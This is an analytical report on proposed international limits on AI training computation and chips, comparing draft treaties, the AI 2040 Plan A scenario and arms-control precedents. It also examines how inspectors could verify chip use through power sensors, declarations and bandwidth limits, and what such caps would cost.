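### Exemptions after the count

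The ceiling applies to training for any purpose. A company that used 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model for weather forecasts would violate the agreement even if the model could do nothing else. Under the draft, the parties also assume that a developer that breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

The draft sets this general rule first and then allows exemptions. The technical body could exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considered safe. Suppose a carmaker and a chatbot company each want to train a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Both runs would be prohibited at first, but the carmaker could obtain an exemption and train under supervision, while the chatbot company probably could not.

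The draft limits the exemptions mainly by controlling who can grant them. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, and either could veto a decision by the technical body. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It had a council of 15 countries and required a two-thirds majority for each exemption, so neither the United States nor China could have blocked an exemption alone.

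The earlier version was also more lenient towards medium-sized runs. The developer could go ahead if the international agency did not respond within 30 days, although the agency could extend the deadline. The later draft requires the approval of both American and Chinese inspectors. The change probably makes the agreement easier for the two governments to trust, but it lets each obstruct the other's harmless projects.

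Under New START, a government could object to the other side's bomber conversion but not block it. The AI draft would give governments much more power by letting either one reject an exemption in advance, so they would have less need to argue about exemptions afterwards.

Even without its carve-outs, the draft's limits depend partly on use. It counts computation for training but not for running a finished model, so inspectors have to tell the two apart inside each declared facility. In a talk published as *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledged that distinguishing benign from dangerous AI activity would be difficult. A ceiling on the number of chips would avoid this problem, but the draft lets a country own as many chips as it likes if it declares them and accepts monitoring.

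Nuclear testing treaties set a precedent for a limit that applies regardless of purpose. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which Scher and colleagues cite, limited American and Soviet underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. It did not cover peaceful nuclear explosions, such as those used for excavation. The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976 applied the same limit to each of those explosions, so neither country could avoid it by calling a weapons test peaceful.

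### Other ways to draw the line

An earlier proposal, *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap*, also relied on a ban above a set amount of computation. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, gives as an example a much higher ceiling of 10^27 FLOP for training. It would also limit how fast a developer could run a finished model to 10^20 operations per second, about the capacity of 100,000 H100s. Because this proposal restricts both training and inference, it disregards how a model is used more fully than the draft by Scher and colleagues does.

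Under its counting rules, a distilled model's total includes the computation used to train the larger model it was distilled from. If the larger model took 8 × 10^26 FLOP and the smaller one took 3 × 10^26, the smaller one counts as 1.1 × 10^27 and exceeds the limit, although its own training would not. Without this rule, a developer could repeatedly use one legal model to train the next.

But if people compare several trained models and keep only one, the discarded models do not count toward its total. A developer could train ten models just under the ceiling and choose the best. Scher and colleagues would close part of this gap by counting a large automated search for better training settings as a training run.

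The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes a rule based on use. The government would identify the kinds of automated AI research most likely to create severe risks and set a threshold for them. It would encourage developers who crossed the threshold to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving customers and developing applications. This would preserve more of the benefits of AI than a general ceiling, but someone would have to distinguish the risky research from a company's other uses of its chips.

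### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, combines a general count of chips with different rules for different uses. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote it as a year-by-year scenario and describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, a US-China agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan calls for a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries keep developing AI at a safer pace.

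The two governments would begin by counting AI chips. They would jointly control the supply of new ones and trace existing ones through sales records and the visible size of data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed to the plan, reports an AI Futures Project estimate that this could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Almost all the chips, whatever their use, would go to secure data centres that both countries could audit.

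The rules inside those data centres would depend on use. According to *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the deal would begin with a worldwide halt to new training, but companies could keep serving customers with existing models. After further negotiations, training would resume under "total research transparency". Developers would publish their methods and the activity in their research data centres, but not the finished models' parameters.

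Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, told Lawfare in August 2026 that the plan has two types of data centre. Centres that serve customers would remain private, and centres used for training would publish their activity. Slow connections between chips in the private centres would make training there very inefficient. The plan would therefore physically separate the two uses, much as New START barred most nuclear and conventional bombers from sharing a base.

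The pace of training would depend on a capability ceiling that both countries would raise together. In the schedule that Gan (2026) summarises in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the two countries reach a deal in 2029, pause development in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart it in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its computing capacity, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Training is allowed only in audited clusters.

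Some of the plan's numerical limits depend on use. A critical review, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, reports a worldwide cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1 per cent of the world's current stock, for customer services that keep no record of users' requests. The cap rises to 100 million for services with a weaker guarantee of privacy and to 100 billion for those with none. The same chip could therefore fall under any of the three limits, depending on how its operator handled users' data.

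The AI Futures Project also suggests a domestic rule that governments could adopt sooner. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, give the example of requiring a company to use 80 per cent of its computing capacity to serve customers and no more than 20 per cent for research and development. A company with 100,000 chips could use up to 20,000 for research, and more if it bought more chips, so the rule would limit the share of capacity used for research but not the total amount.

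Plan A also handles breakout differently from New START, which limited empty launchers as well as loaded ones. Plan A would let countries add large amounts of computing capacity but make the new data centres easy to destroy if the deal collapsed. In the scenario, China builds its new centres in Canada and the United States builds its in Mongolia. Each country would expect its rival to seize its centres after a breakdown and would destroy them to prevent that. Without this arrangement, the extra chips would speed up any new race. Kokotajlo guessed that ten times as much computing capacity would make research about three times as fast.

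Astral Codex Ten cites New START's suspension and expiry as a warning that arms-control agreements do not last forever. The plan's work is therefore meant to be finished within a decade or two, whereas Scher and colleagues would keep their ban in place for as long as the danger lasts, possibly for decades.

Its main weakness as an agreement is that it does not settle in advance what the parties may train. In one episode, American regulators want to ban a new training method, but Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until both countries agree to ban it. The critical review objects that an agreement should include a procedure for settling such disputes, especially when either side could respond by destroying the other's data centres. A reply on behalf of the project says that its members debated how much structure to impose, and that transparency would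 be better than the present situation even if governments had to settle each case separately.

New START also had no way to break a deadlock in its commission, but its text stated what counted and how much each side could have, which left fewer questions for the commission. The fixed thresholds in the draft by Scher and colleagues offer more of that certainty. However, the draft's technical body could propose changes to them, and its director could change a threshold immediately for 30 days if waiting would create a security risk.

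### Have governments agreed to any limit?

As of December 2026, no international agreement in force limits AI chips or training computation. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their proposal did not exist. Rodriguez and Cox report that the AI Futures Project put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies before inviting China to match the rules.

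In 2026, Kokotajlo told Lawfare that about a thousand employees of AI companies had signed a petition for governments to have the power to slow AI development and to coordinate this internationally. He said OpenAI and Anthropic had broadly endorsed it. This is support for the power to impose a limit, but not for any particular number or counting rule.

In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office said that Prime Minister Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. None of these is a limit on chips or computation, though independent checks could help governments build the trust that a limit would need.

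The table sorts the main rules by what they count and whether use matters.

| Rule | What it counts | Does use matter? | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training above 10^25 FLOP | Yes, it covers only general-purpose models and exempts some research and military uses | Duties | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Training above 10^26 FLOP | Only in that the model must be general-purpose | Duties | In force |
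| New York's RAISE Act | Training above 10^26 FLOP | Only in that the model must be general-purpose | Duties | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Training above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Yes, through the training data | Reports to the government | Rescinded in January 2025 |
| US country quotas | Total performance of imported chips | No, but small orders are exempt | Ceiling | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
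| US data-centre chip rule | Performance of each chip | Yes, for chips below a set speed | Export controls | Adopted in 2023 and weakened by the reuse of gaming cards |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | Training above 10^24 FLOP and chip groups above 16 H100-equivalents | Training counts whatever its purpose, with exemptions afterwards | Ceiling on training and registration of chips | Proposal |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Training above 10^27 FLOP and inference above 10^20 operations per second | No | Ceiling | Proposal |
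| Plan A | Nearly all AI chips, then activity in data centres | Not for registration, but training and customer services have different rules | Registration, publication of research and a rising limit on capability | Proposal |

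## Can inspectors tell one use of AI chips from another?

An exemption for some uses of AI chips works only if inspectors can recognise those uses. The most important distinction is between training a model and running a finished one. In 2026, researchers identified most training from the electricity it used, but the two most detailed tests involved a single chip and a simulated data centre. The methods governments could use today, such as site visits and interviews, give weaker evidence of what a chip is computing.

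### When do countries accept inspections?

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe ask why countries have managed to limit some technologies and not others. They rate 24 military technologies on distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and integration, which is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Distinguishability depends partly on how fast an owner can convert the technology, because a slow conversion gives others time to notice.

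If a technology's uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely. If the technology is also highly integrated, close inspection is risky, because a visit to check one thing reveals many others. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control. They found five cases in it, including cyber weapons and modern drones. Only one produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system.

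Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear technology has few other uses, so a country can admit inspectors to its nuclear plants without revealing much about the rest of its armed forces.

The uses of a technology can become easier to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles and wanted inspections, because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s its missiles were in underground silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch centres. American officials could distinguish the missiles from the space rockets at a distance and stopped demanding inspections.

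The table's first two rating columns follow Vaynman and Volpe. They left components such as microprocessors out of their data, but they expect military AI to fall into the dead zone. The last column adds the distinction that a carve-out would need.

| Technology | Military or civilian? | Integration | Restricted or permitted use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles | Easy to tell since about 1970 | Low | Hard to tell a nuclear payload from a conventional one |
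| Bombers | Easy to tell | High | Possible to tell after a physical conversion, with inspections |
| AI chips | Hard to tell | High | Partly possible to tell training from inference, with sensors |

Even if inspectors cannot tell military AI from civilian AI, they might be able to tell training from inference, because the two make a chip do different physical work. Similarly, a missile is easy to tell from a space rocket, but two missiles of the same type are hard to tell apart when they carry different warheads.

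Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, use a mathematical model to study the danger of inspection itself. One country may secretly build weapons while another watches. In each period, a secret programme has a chance λ of succeeding, which reveals it to everyone. If it does not succeed, the other country has a chance τ of detecting it. The chance that cheating comes to light in that period is therefore

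λ + τ(1 − λ)

Suppose λ is 5 per cent. If espionage alone gives a τ of 10 per cent, the total is 14.5 per cent. If inspectors raise τ to 60 per cent, the total is 62 per cent. The higher total makes cheating less attractive, but the inspectors may also learn things that would help their own country in a war. An agreement needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspected country would be safer without it. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions.

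Coe and Vaynman's example is Iraq, which they say obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War because it believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Other countries could therefore never be sure that its weapons programmes had ended.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies both theories to AI. A large computing cluster is a visible industrial site, which helps inspectors. But the same cluster may serve customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces, and the data that show compliance could also show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power. Better technology may not help, because the tools that improve monitoring can also improve espionage, as *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out. Daley adds that a country must consider what a rival's future AI systems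 might learn from today's inspection data.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "layers" of verification for rules on large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months. The three technological layers are security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle verify compliance alone, but several together would be harder for a violator to defeat.

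Several of the technical methods start with a declaration in which the operator lists what each chip did and when. Inspectors then check the declaration for false entries and gaps. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this "compute accounting". After confirming the declared work, inspectors calculate whether the remaining chip-hours would be enough for a forbidden training run.

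That remainder has to be small. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors confirm 90 per cent of them, the rest would allow about 2.6 × 10^24 operations at full rated speed, more than twice the ceiling of 10^24 in the 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). To rule out a run of 10^24 operations, inspectors would have to account for about 96 per cent of the chip-hours.

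Inspectors can confirm an entry by re-running part of the job. During training, the operator saves copies of the model at intervals and records which data it used. An inspector starts from one copy, repeats the next stretch of training and compares the result with the next copy. Checking a random sample of entries can be enough. If 1 per cent of the entries were false and re-running always exposed a false one, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one.

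To re-run an operator's work, inspectors need its code, data and model, which are its most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart would therefore do this in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, which they call "a tall order". Baker and colleagues identify another unsolved problem: an operator might design code or data to make a false declaration pass the check. Even an honest operator can get slightly different answers from running the same model twice, so inspectors need to know how much difference to allow.

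### What power use reveals

Sensors can show what chips are doing without access to the code. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested this on one Nvidia H200 chip. They clamped a current probe around its power cables and made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran one of 17 language models or did one of 25 non-AI tasks. Their software sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training stood out mainly when the chip updated the model's parameters, which it does not do during inference.

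Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways that slowed the training by 28 to 69 per cent. They tested the software on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99 per cent of cases for three disguises, but only 48 to 88 per cent for the fourth. An extra rule raised that to at least 98 per cent, but they had designed the rule for that disguise, and an inspector could not do the same for a disguise that was new to them.

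Software that is 97 per cent accurate would also make many errors in continuous use. One chip generates 17,280 five-second recordings a day, and the software would mislabel about 500 of them. Inspectors would have to combine many recordings before accusing anyone.

A slower power meter could monitor a whole data centre. When many chips train a model together, they alternate about once a second between computing at high power and exchanging results at lower power. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, adapted a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave research to track this cycle as its timing drifts. In simulations, the technique detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, or about three false alarms a day under continuous monitoring.

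Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways of disguising training, and only one was effective, hiding it in up to 73 per cent of the recordings. Over a full day, the method still detected at least 87 per cent of the training runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93 to 267 per cent more computation to reach the same result. These detection rates are for a simulated data centre, and the researchers had to choose many characteristics of its inference work themselves.

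Chips also report their own power use and temperature. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used these readings to classify 93 training workloads (59 of them disguised), 40 inference workloads and 19 others. Gargiulo and Kulp report that accuracy averaged 98.2 per cent but fell to 42.6 per cent for the hardest disguise. A government could falsify the readings, because the operator's own software collects them. An external sensor avoids that problem but needs protection against tampering.

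Inspectors cannot tell directly from power readings how many operations a chip has performed. To check a ceiling on FLOP, they would also need to know the number format, because a chip's peak speed depends on it. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) cites Nvidia's peak speeds for an older chip, the A100, which range from 19.5 trillion operations per second with 32-bit numbers to 624 trillion with 8-bit integers.

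Sensors can also expose secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research in which physical signals from chips revealed a model's design and even its parameters. A fast sensor on every chip gives inspectors better evidence than a slow meter on the building, but it also gives the inspected country more reason to fear for its secrets. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem, because a measurement that identifies a warhead may also reveal its design. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) cites research on warhead verification.

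### Cables, chips and visitors

Inspectors could also make large training runs physically difficult. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Slow connections are enough to run a finished language model, which mostly receives and sends text. But they would hinder training across several groups, because the groups would have to exchange updates to the whole model.

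One update to a model with 10 billion parameters takes up 20 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. A connection that carries one megabyte per second would take five and a half hours to send it, but could carry about 170,000 words of text every second.

This method exposes few secrets because inspectors never see the code, and Scher and Thiergart think it needs only minor changes to existing technology. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that developers are learning to train with much less communication. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

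Bandwidth limits also enforce a high ceiling on training better than a low one. At full rated speed, an isolated group of 128 H100s would need 25 years to perform 10^26 operations but only about three months to perform 10^24. Bandwidth limits would therefore do little to enforce MIRI's lower ceiling without other checks.

Inspectors could tap the connections instead of slowing them, and compare the traffic with the declared work. Baker and colleagues think both sides could vet such devices and fit them to existing chips, although the strongest versions would need new hardware around the chip. The traffic can include programs and parts of the model, so the device would have to analyse it internally and report only the result. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one device of this general kind in less than two years. In April 2026 *Hardware-Level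 Governance of AI Compute* still classed the approach as needing research and development.

Monitoring features built into the chip could have the smallest margin of error. An H100 already has counters for its operations and data transfers, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and they offer little protection against a determined operator. A more secure chip would keep its records in a protected area and release only a signed statement of, for example, the total computation used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such features, plus four years for enough of the new chips to enter use. Governments would also have to trust whoever made the chips.

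Inspectors visiting a site can count chips, install cameras and check that machines are off without any new technology, but they cannot tell what a chip is computing by looking at it. The staff may know, and Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews among the methods closest to ready. The success of these methods would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal or convincing those people were.

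| Method | What it could show | What it could expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and re-running | Whether the declared work took place | Code, data and models | Needs research and a trusted data centre |
| Power measurement | Whether the activity resembles training | Work patterns and perhaps a model's design | Tested on one chip and in simulation |
| Bandwidth limits | That training across many groups is impractical | Little beyond the layout of the site | Near-term, but vulnerable to new training methods |
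| Network taps | Whether traffic matches the declaration | Programs and model data, if the device leaks | Needs research |
| On-chip mechanisms | How much computation took place, and perhaps for what | Little if secure, almost everything if not | Years away |
| Inspectors on site | How many chips there are and whether they are on | Site layout and nearby equipment | Available now |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Undeclared work that staff know about | Anything else the staff know | Available soon, with uncertain results |

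### Three hard cases

Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the software adjusts the model's parameters to favour the better attempts. Making the attempts is inference, and it can use much of the computation. The draft treaty that accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* counts reinforcement learning as training, but a sensor might record long periods of inference and only occasional parameter updates.

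Gargiulo and Kulp's 2026 power experiments recorded three kinds of training but not reinforcement learning, so they do not show how well sensors could identify it. If one group of chips generates the model's attempts at a task and another updates the model, the first group does the same work as it would for customers. Inspectors would have to find out where its answers went. A rule that exempts inference could therefore exempt a large part of modern training unless it also covers inference done for training.

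Conversely, harmless scientific computing can look like training. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation or financial modelling. Gargiulo and Kulp's results are more encouraging, at least for the 25 non-AI tasks they tried. But Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that any job with a rhythm similar to that of training would set off their detector.

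The book's draft treaty would let inspectors restrict the precision of a chip's arithmetic to separate AI from other work. Many simulations need 64-bit numbers, while AI usually runs on 16 bits or fewer. The restriction would not help a laboratory that trains an AI model to forecast the weather, because its work is both science and AI training.

Military work is harder still to verify, because a government may refuse inspection even when it is complying. The book's draft proposes that inspectors treat clusters differently according to how sensitive they are for national security, and its notes call for methods that protect military secrets. The draft does not explain how to verify a cluster that a government refuses to open.

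The closest equivalent to New START's count of covered reentry vehicles would be to count military AI chips regardless of their use. Inspectors could do that without learning what the chips were computing, but military chips would have to come under the same limit as everyone else's.

### How quickly can a chip change its task?

Even if inspectors correctly identify how a chip is being used, their finding may soon be out of date, because an operator can switch the chip from inference to training by loading different software. Restoring a converted B-52's nuclear capability, by contrast, takes physical work on the aircraft.

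Inspectors would therefore have to watch chips far more closely than bombers. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in less than three hours at full rated speed, so inspectors who visited monthly could miss more than 200 forbidden runs between visits. The book's draft requires continuous verification at declared sites.

A forbidden run is also harder to reverse. A government could convert a restored bomber back to conventional use, but people can copy a trained model and keep using it after inspectors discover the run. Daley argues that a system that detects the violation only then "provides information, not a warning".

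Engineers could make chips less flexible. Slow connections and sealed enclosures would force an operator to change the hardware, not just the software, before starting a large training run. Scher and Thiergart also recommend early work on chips that can only do inference. These measures could make training and inference easier to tell apart, much as silos made it easier to tell missiles from space rockets. Chips already in use could still do both.

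### Switching off what nobody can verify

The book's draft treaty has a fallback for chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. If the international agency decides that its methods do not give "sufficient assurance" that the chips are not being used for prohibited work, the operator must switch them off. Inspectors or other approved methods then confirm that they stay off. This check is much easier, and it reveals nothing about what the chips were used for before.

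Suppose a defence ministry has 5,000 AI chips and refuses to let inspectors measure anything. A simple exemption for military use would let it keep running them, and other countries would have to trust its word. Under the fallback, it would have to accept some form of verification or stop using the chips. A climate laboratory could also have to stop using its chips if its simulations looked too much like training, even if it had cooperated fully.

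Under New START, the United States could leave its converted bombers out of the count even while Russia disputed the conversions. The AI draft instead puts the burden of proof on the operator, so a permitted use stays permitted only as long as inspectors can verify it.

The draft does not specify what error rate would count as sufficient assurance. Daley compares this kind of decision to the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963, when the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. Both numbers were political rather than scientific judgements about how much doubt to accept. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspection.

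For AI, the choice of standard could determine whether most large clusters keep running. Baker and colleagues expect that governments could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. If the agency insisted on protection against a determined government, it might have to switch off many clusters doing harmless work. With a lower standard, it would have to rely on methods that researchers have tested mainly on single chips and in simulations.

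## What would an AI limit that ignores use cost, and would it last?

A cap on AI chips would restrict much more legitimate use than New START's missile rule, because serving customers takes up around two-fifths of a leading developer's computing capacity. A cap on each training run would not affect those services, but it would block large models for medicine and science. Both caps would weaken as developers learned to get the same capability from less computation. At the rates researchers have estimated, a model that now takes 10^24 FLOP to train would take 10^22 in four to seven years.

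### One quota for every use

Under a cap on chips, a developer must fit all its work into one quota. In an illustrative model, the economist Gan assumes that a leading developer uses 50 per cent of its computing capacity for capability research (training stronger models), 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent for serving customers.

Suppose a government limits such a developer to 100,000 H100s and later lowers the limit to 80,000. The table shows two ways the developer could respond.

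| Use | Quota of 100,000 | Quota of 80,000, cut from research | Quota of 80,000, cut from customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 50,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| Safety research | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Serving customers | 45,000 | 45,000 | 25,000 |

The developer chooses where to make the cut, so the government cannot be sure that a smaller quota will slow research. Gan also assumes that research speed grows with the square root of its computing capacity. On that assumption, capability research slows by about 23 per cent if it takes the whole cut. If the developer instead cuts every use by 20 per cent, customers lose 20 per cent of their capacity but research slows by only 11 per cent.

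A quota also makes safety research compete with profitable work for chips. To double the chips used for safety research from 5,000 to 10,000, the developer would have to take a tenth of those used for capability research or a ninth of those serving customers. Without a quota, it could buy 5,000 more.

Gan's shares are assumptions, but available figures are fairly close to them. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that the AI company Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on running models for customers, a split of roughly 60 to 40. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's estimate that safety work used about 6 per cent of its research computing in one week of July 2026. Together, these figures put safety work at a little under 4 per cent of Anthropic's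 total computing, though they come from different years.

The split may also have changed. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than those two categories combined for all of 2025.

The Trident plan would have used about 3 per cent of New START's limit on delivery vehicles and 6 per cent of its limit on warheads, while serving customers would use 40 to 45 per cent of an AI developer's quota. The United States could accept the missile rule partly because it wanted only a few conventional missiles. An AI developer, however, earns its income from serving customers, which would compete with research for the quota.

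Growth would make such a limit more burdensome. Spending on computing is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI (You). If chip prices stayed the same, a cap fixed at today's level would leave Anthropic a year from now with a quarter of the capacity it would otherwise have. New START's limits were also close to what the two countries already had, but neither country was trying to expand its missile force that quickly.

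A national cap would also affect many organisations that train no leading models. Epoch AI puts the world's computing power for AI at around 20 million H100-equivalents and estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the operating supply at the end of 2025. Governments could instead give quotas only to the largest developers, but they would have to decide whose chips to count. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that some developers mainly rent their computing capacity from other companies. A quota on the chips a developer owns would miss most of the capacity these developers use.

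### A ceiling on each training run

A ceiling on training lets a company serve as many customers as it can buy chips for, but it restricts anyone who wants to train a large model, whatever the purpose. Suppose a group of hospitals wants a medical model that needs 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The group could train it on 1,000 H100s in about three months, but would need an exemption under the 10^24 FLOP ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose.

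The hospitals might keep some of the benefit by training an existing general model further on medical records, since the draft allows up to 10^23 FLOP of added training. The overall loss to medicine and science depends on how often this is a good substitute, and there seems to be no public estimate of that.

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up beneficial AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They chose a low ceiling because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. The ceiling would prohibit training another model like gpt-oss-120B, an openly available OpenAI model that took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

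The two kinds of cap therefore burden different organizations. A chip cap limits a company that only runs existing models, but a training ceiling does not. If a laboratory needs one large training run, a chip cap may only make the run take longer, since 1,000 chips can eventually do the work of 10,000, whereas a training ceiling forbids the run no matter how long the laboratory waits.

### What could the permitted chips do?

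A training ceiling is less of a burden partly because it leaves so many chips in use, but their owners could use those chips for forbidden training. At 40 per cent of an H100's rated speed, which a large training run might achieve, 10^24 operations take about 700,000 chip-hours. The table divides this total among groups of different sizes, and does the same for 10^26 operations, about the size of the largest runs of 2025.

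| H100s diverted to training | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 20,000 | 35 hours | 146 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

A company with 2 million H100s would need to divert only 1 per cent of them to get the 20,000 in the third row. It could then finish a run at the ceiling within two days and match the largest models of 2025 within five months. These times assume fast connections between the chips, which data centres built only to serve customers may lack.

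A chip cap reduces this danger because it limits how many chips there are to divert. In the example with a quota of 100,000 chips, a developer that diverted all 45,000 chips that serve customers could perform 10^26 operations in about 65 days. If the number of chips quadrupled, as it could under a training ceiling, the time would fall to about 16 days.

### Why a fixed number loses force

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the amount needed falls by a factor r each year, the time until a hundredth is enough is

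t = ln(100) / ln(r)

If r is about three, as is commonly assumed, a model that now takes 10^24 FLOP to train would take 10^22 in 4.2 years. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets its ceiling at 10^24 FLOP and lets developers train without permission below 10^22.

Patel and Han (2026) give a newer, lower estimate in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models using the best public methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025, then compared them on ten fairly easy tests. Better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and better models and training methods by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a factor of about 44 in six years, or 1.9 a year. At that rate, the hundredfold fall takes about seven years.

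Patel and Han's largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP, and they warn that better data might help large models less. They also point out that much research on model design aimed to make very large runs possible, a benefit that tests on small models cannot measure. Davidson (2026) writes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help little in small runs and much more in large ones. A developer held to 10^24 FLOP might therefore gain less from new methods than one without a limit.

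The latest evidence from a leading company shows a sharp acceleration, though on a different measure. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed this record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

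This does not mean that the computation needed for a given model is falling seven times as fast. Loss also falls when a developer uses more computation, so an estimate of efficiency would have to account for how much computation went into each model. The data also cover only 13 models from one company, all tested on a sample of its own code.

The acceleration might also be temporary. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong commenter gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. Such a burst would not continue at the same rate. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR noted on 5 December that two broad indices of AI capability show no matching break in trend.

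Still, efficiency could improve much faster than it has. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Pachocki's view that AI could help produce a burst of breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027. The table therefore includes a hypothetical tenfold rate. The middle column covers the largest group of chips that the draft leaves unmonitored, which now needs five years to perform 10^24 operations.

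| Annual fall in the computation needed | Until 16 H100s can match that result in one year | Until 10^22 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 2.5 years | About 7 years |
| Threefold | 1.5 years | 4.2 years |
| Tenfold | 8 months | 2 years |

The limit on unmonitored hardware would thus weaken well before the training thresholds did. By the time 10^22 FLOP was enough, 16 H100s could perform that much computation in 18 days.

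The same progress would make the ceiling less of a burden on harmless work. At the threefold rate, the hospitals' model would fit under it after one year. But that progress would also make a fixed ceiling less effective, and governments that kept lowering it to compensate would continue to burden harmless work.

### Gains the count would miss

A training ceiling does not limit how much computation a developer uses to run a finished model. If a model writes 100,000 words of reasoning before it answers instead of 1,000, the answer takes roughly a hundred times as much computation, but none of it counts as training. New START had a similar gap, because boost-glide weapons could serve the same purpose as ballistic missiles without meeting the treaty's definition of one.

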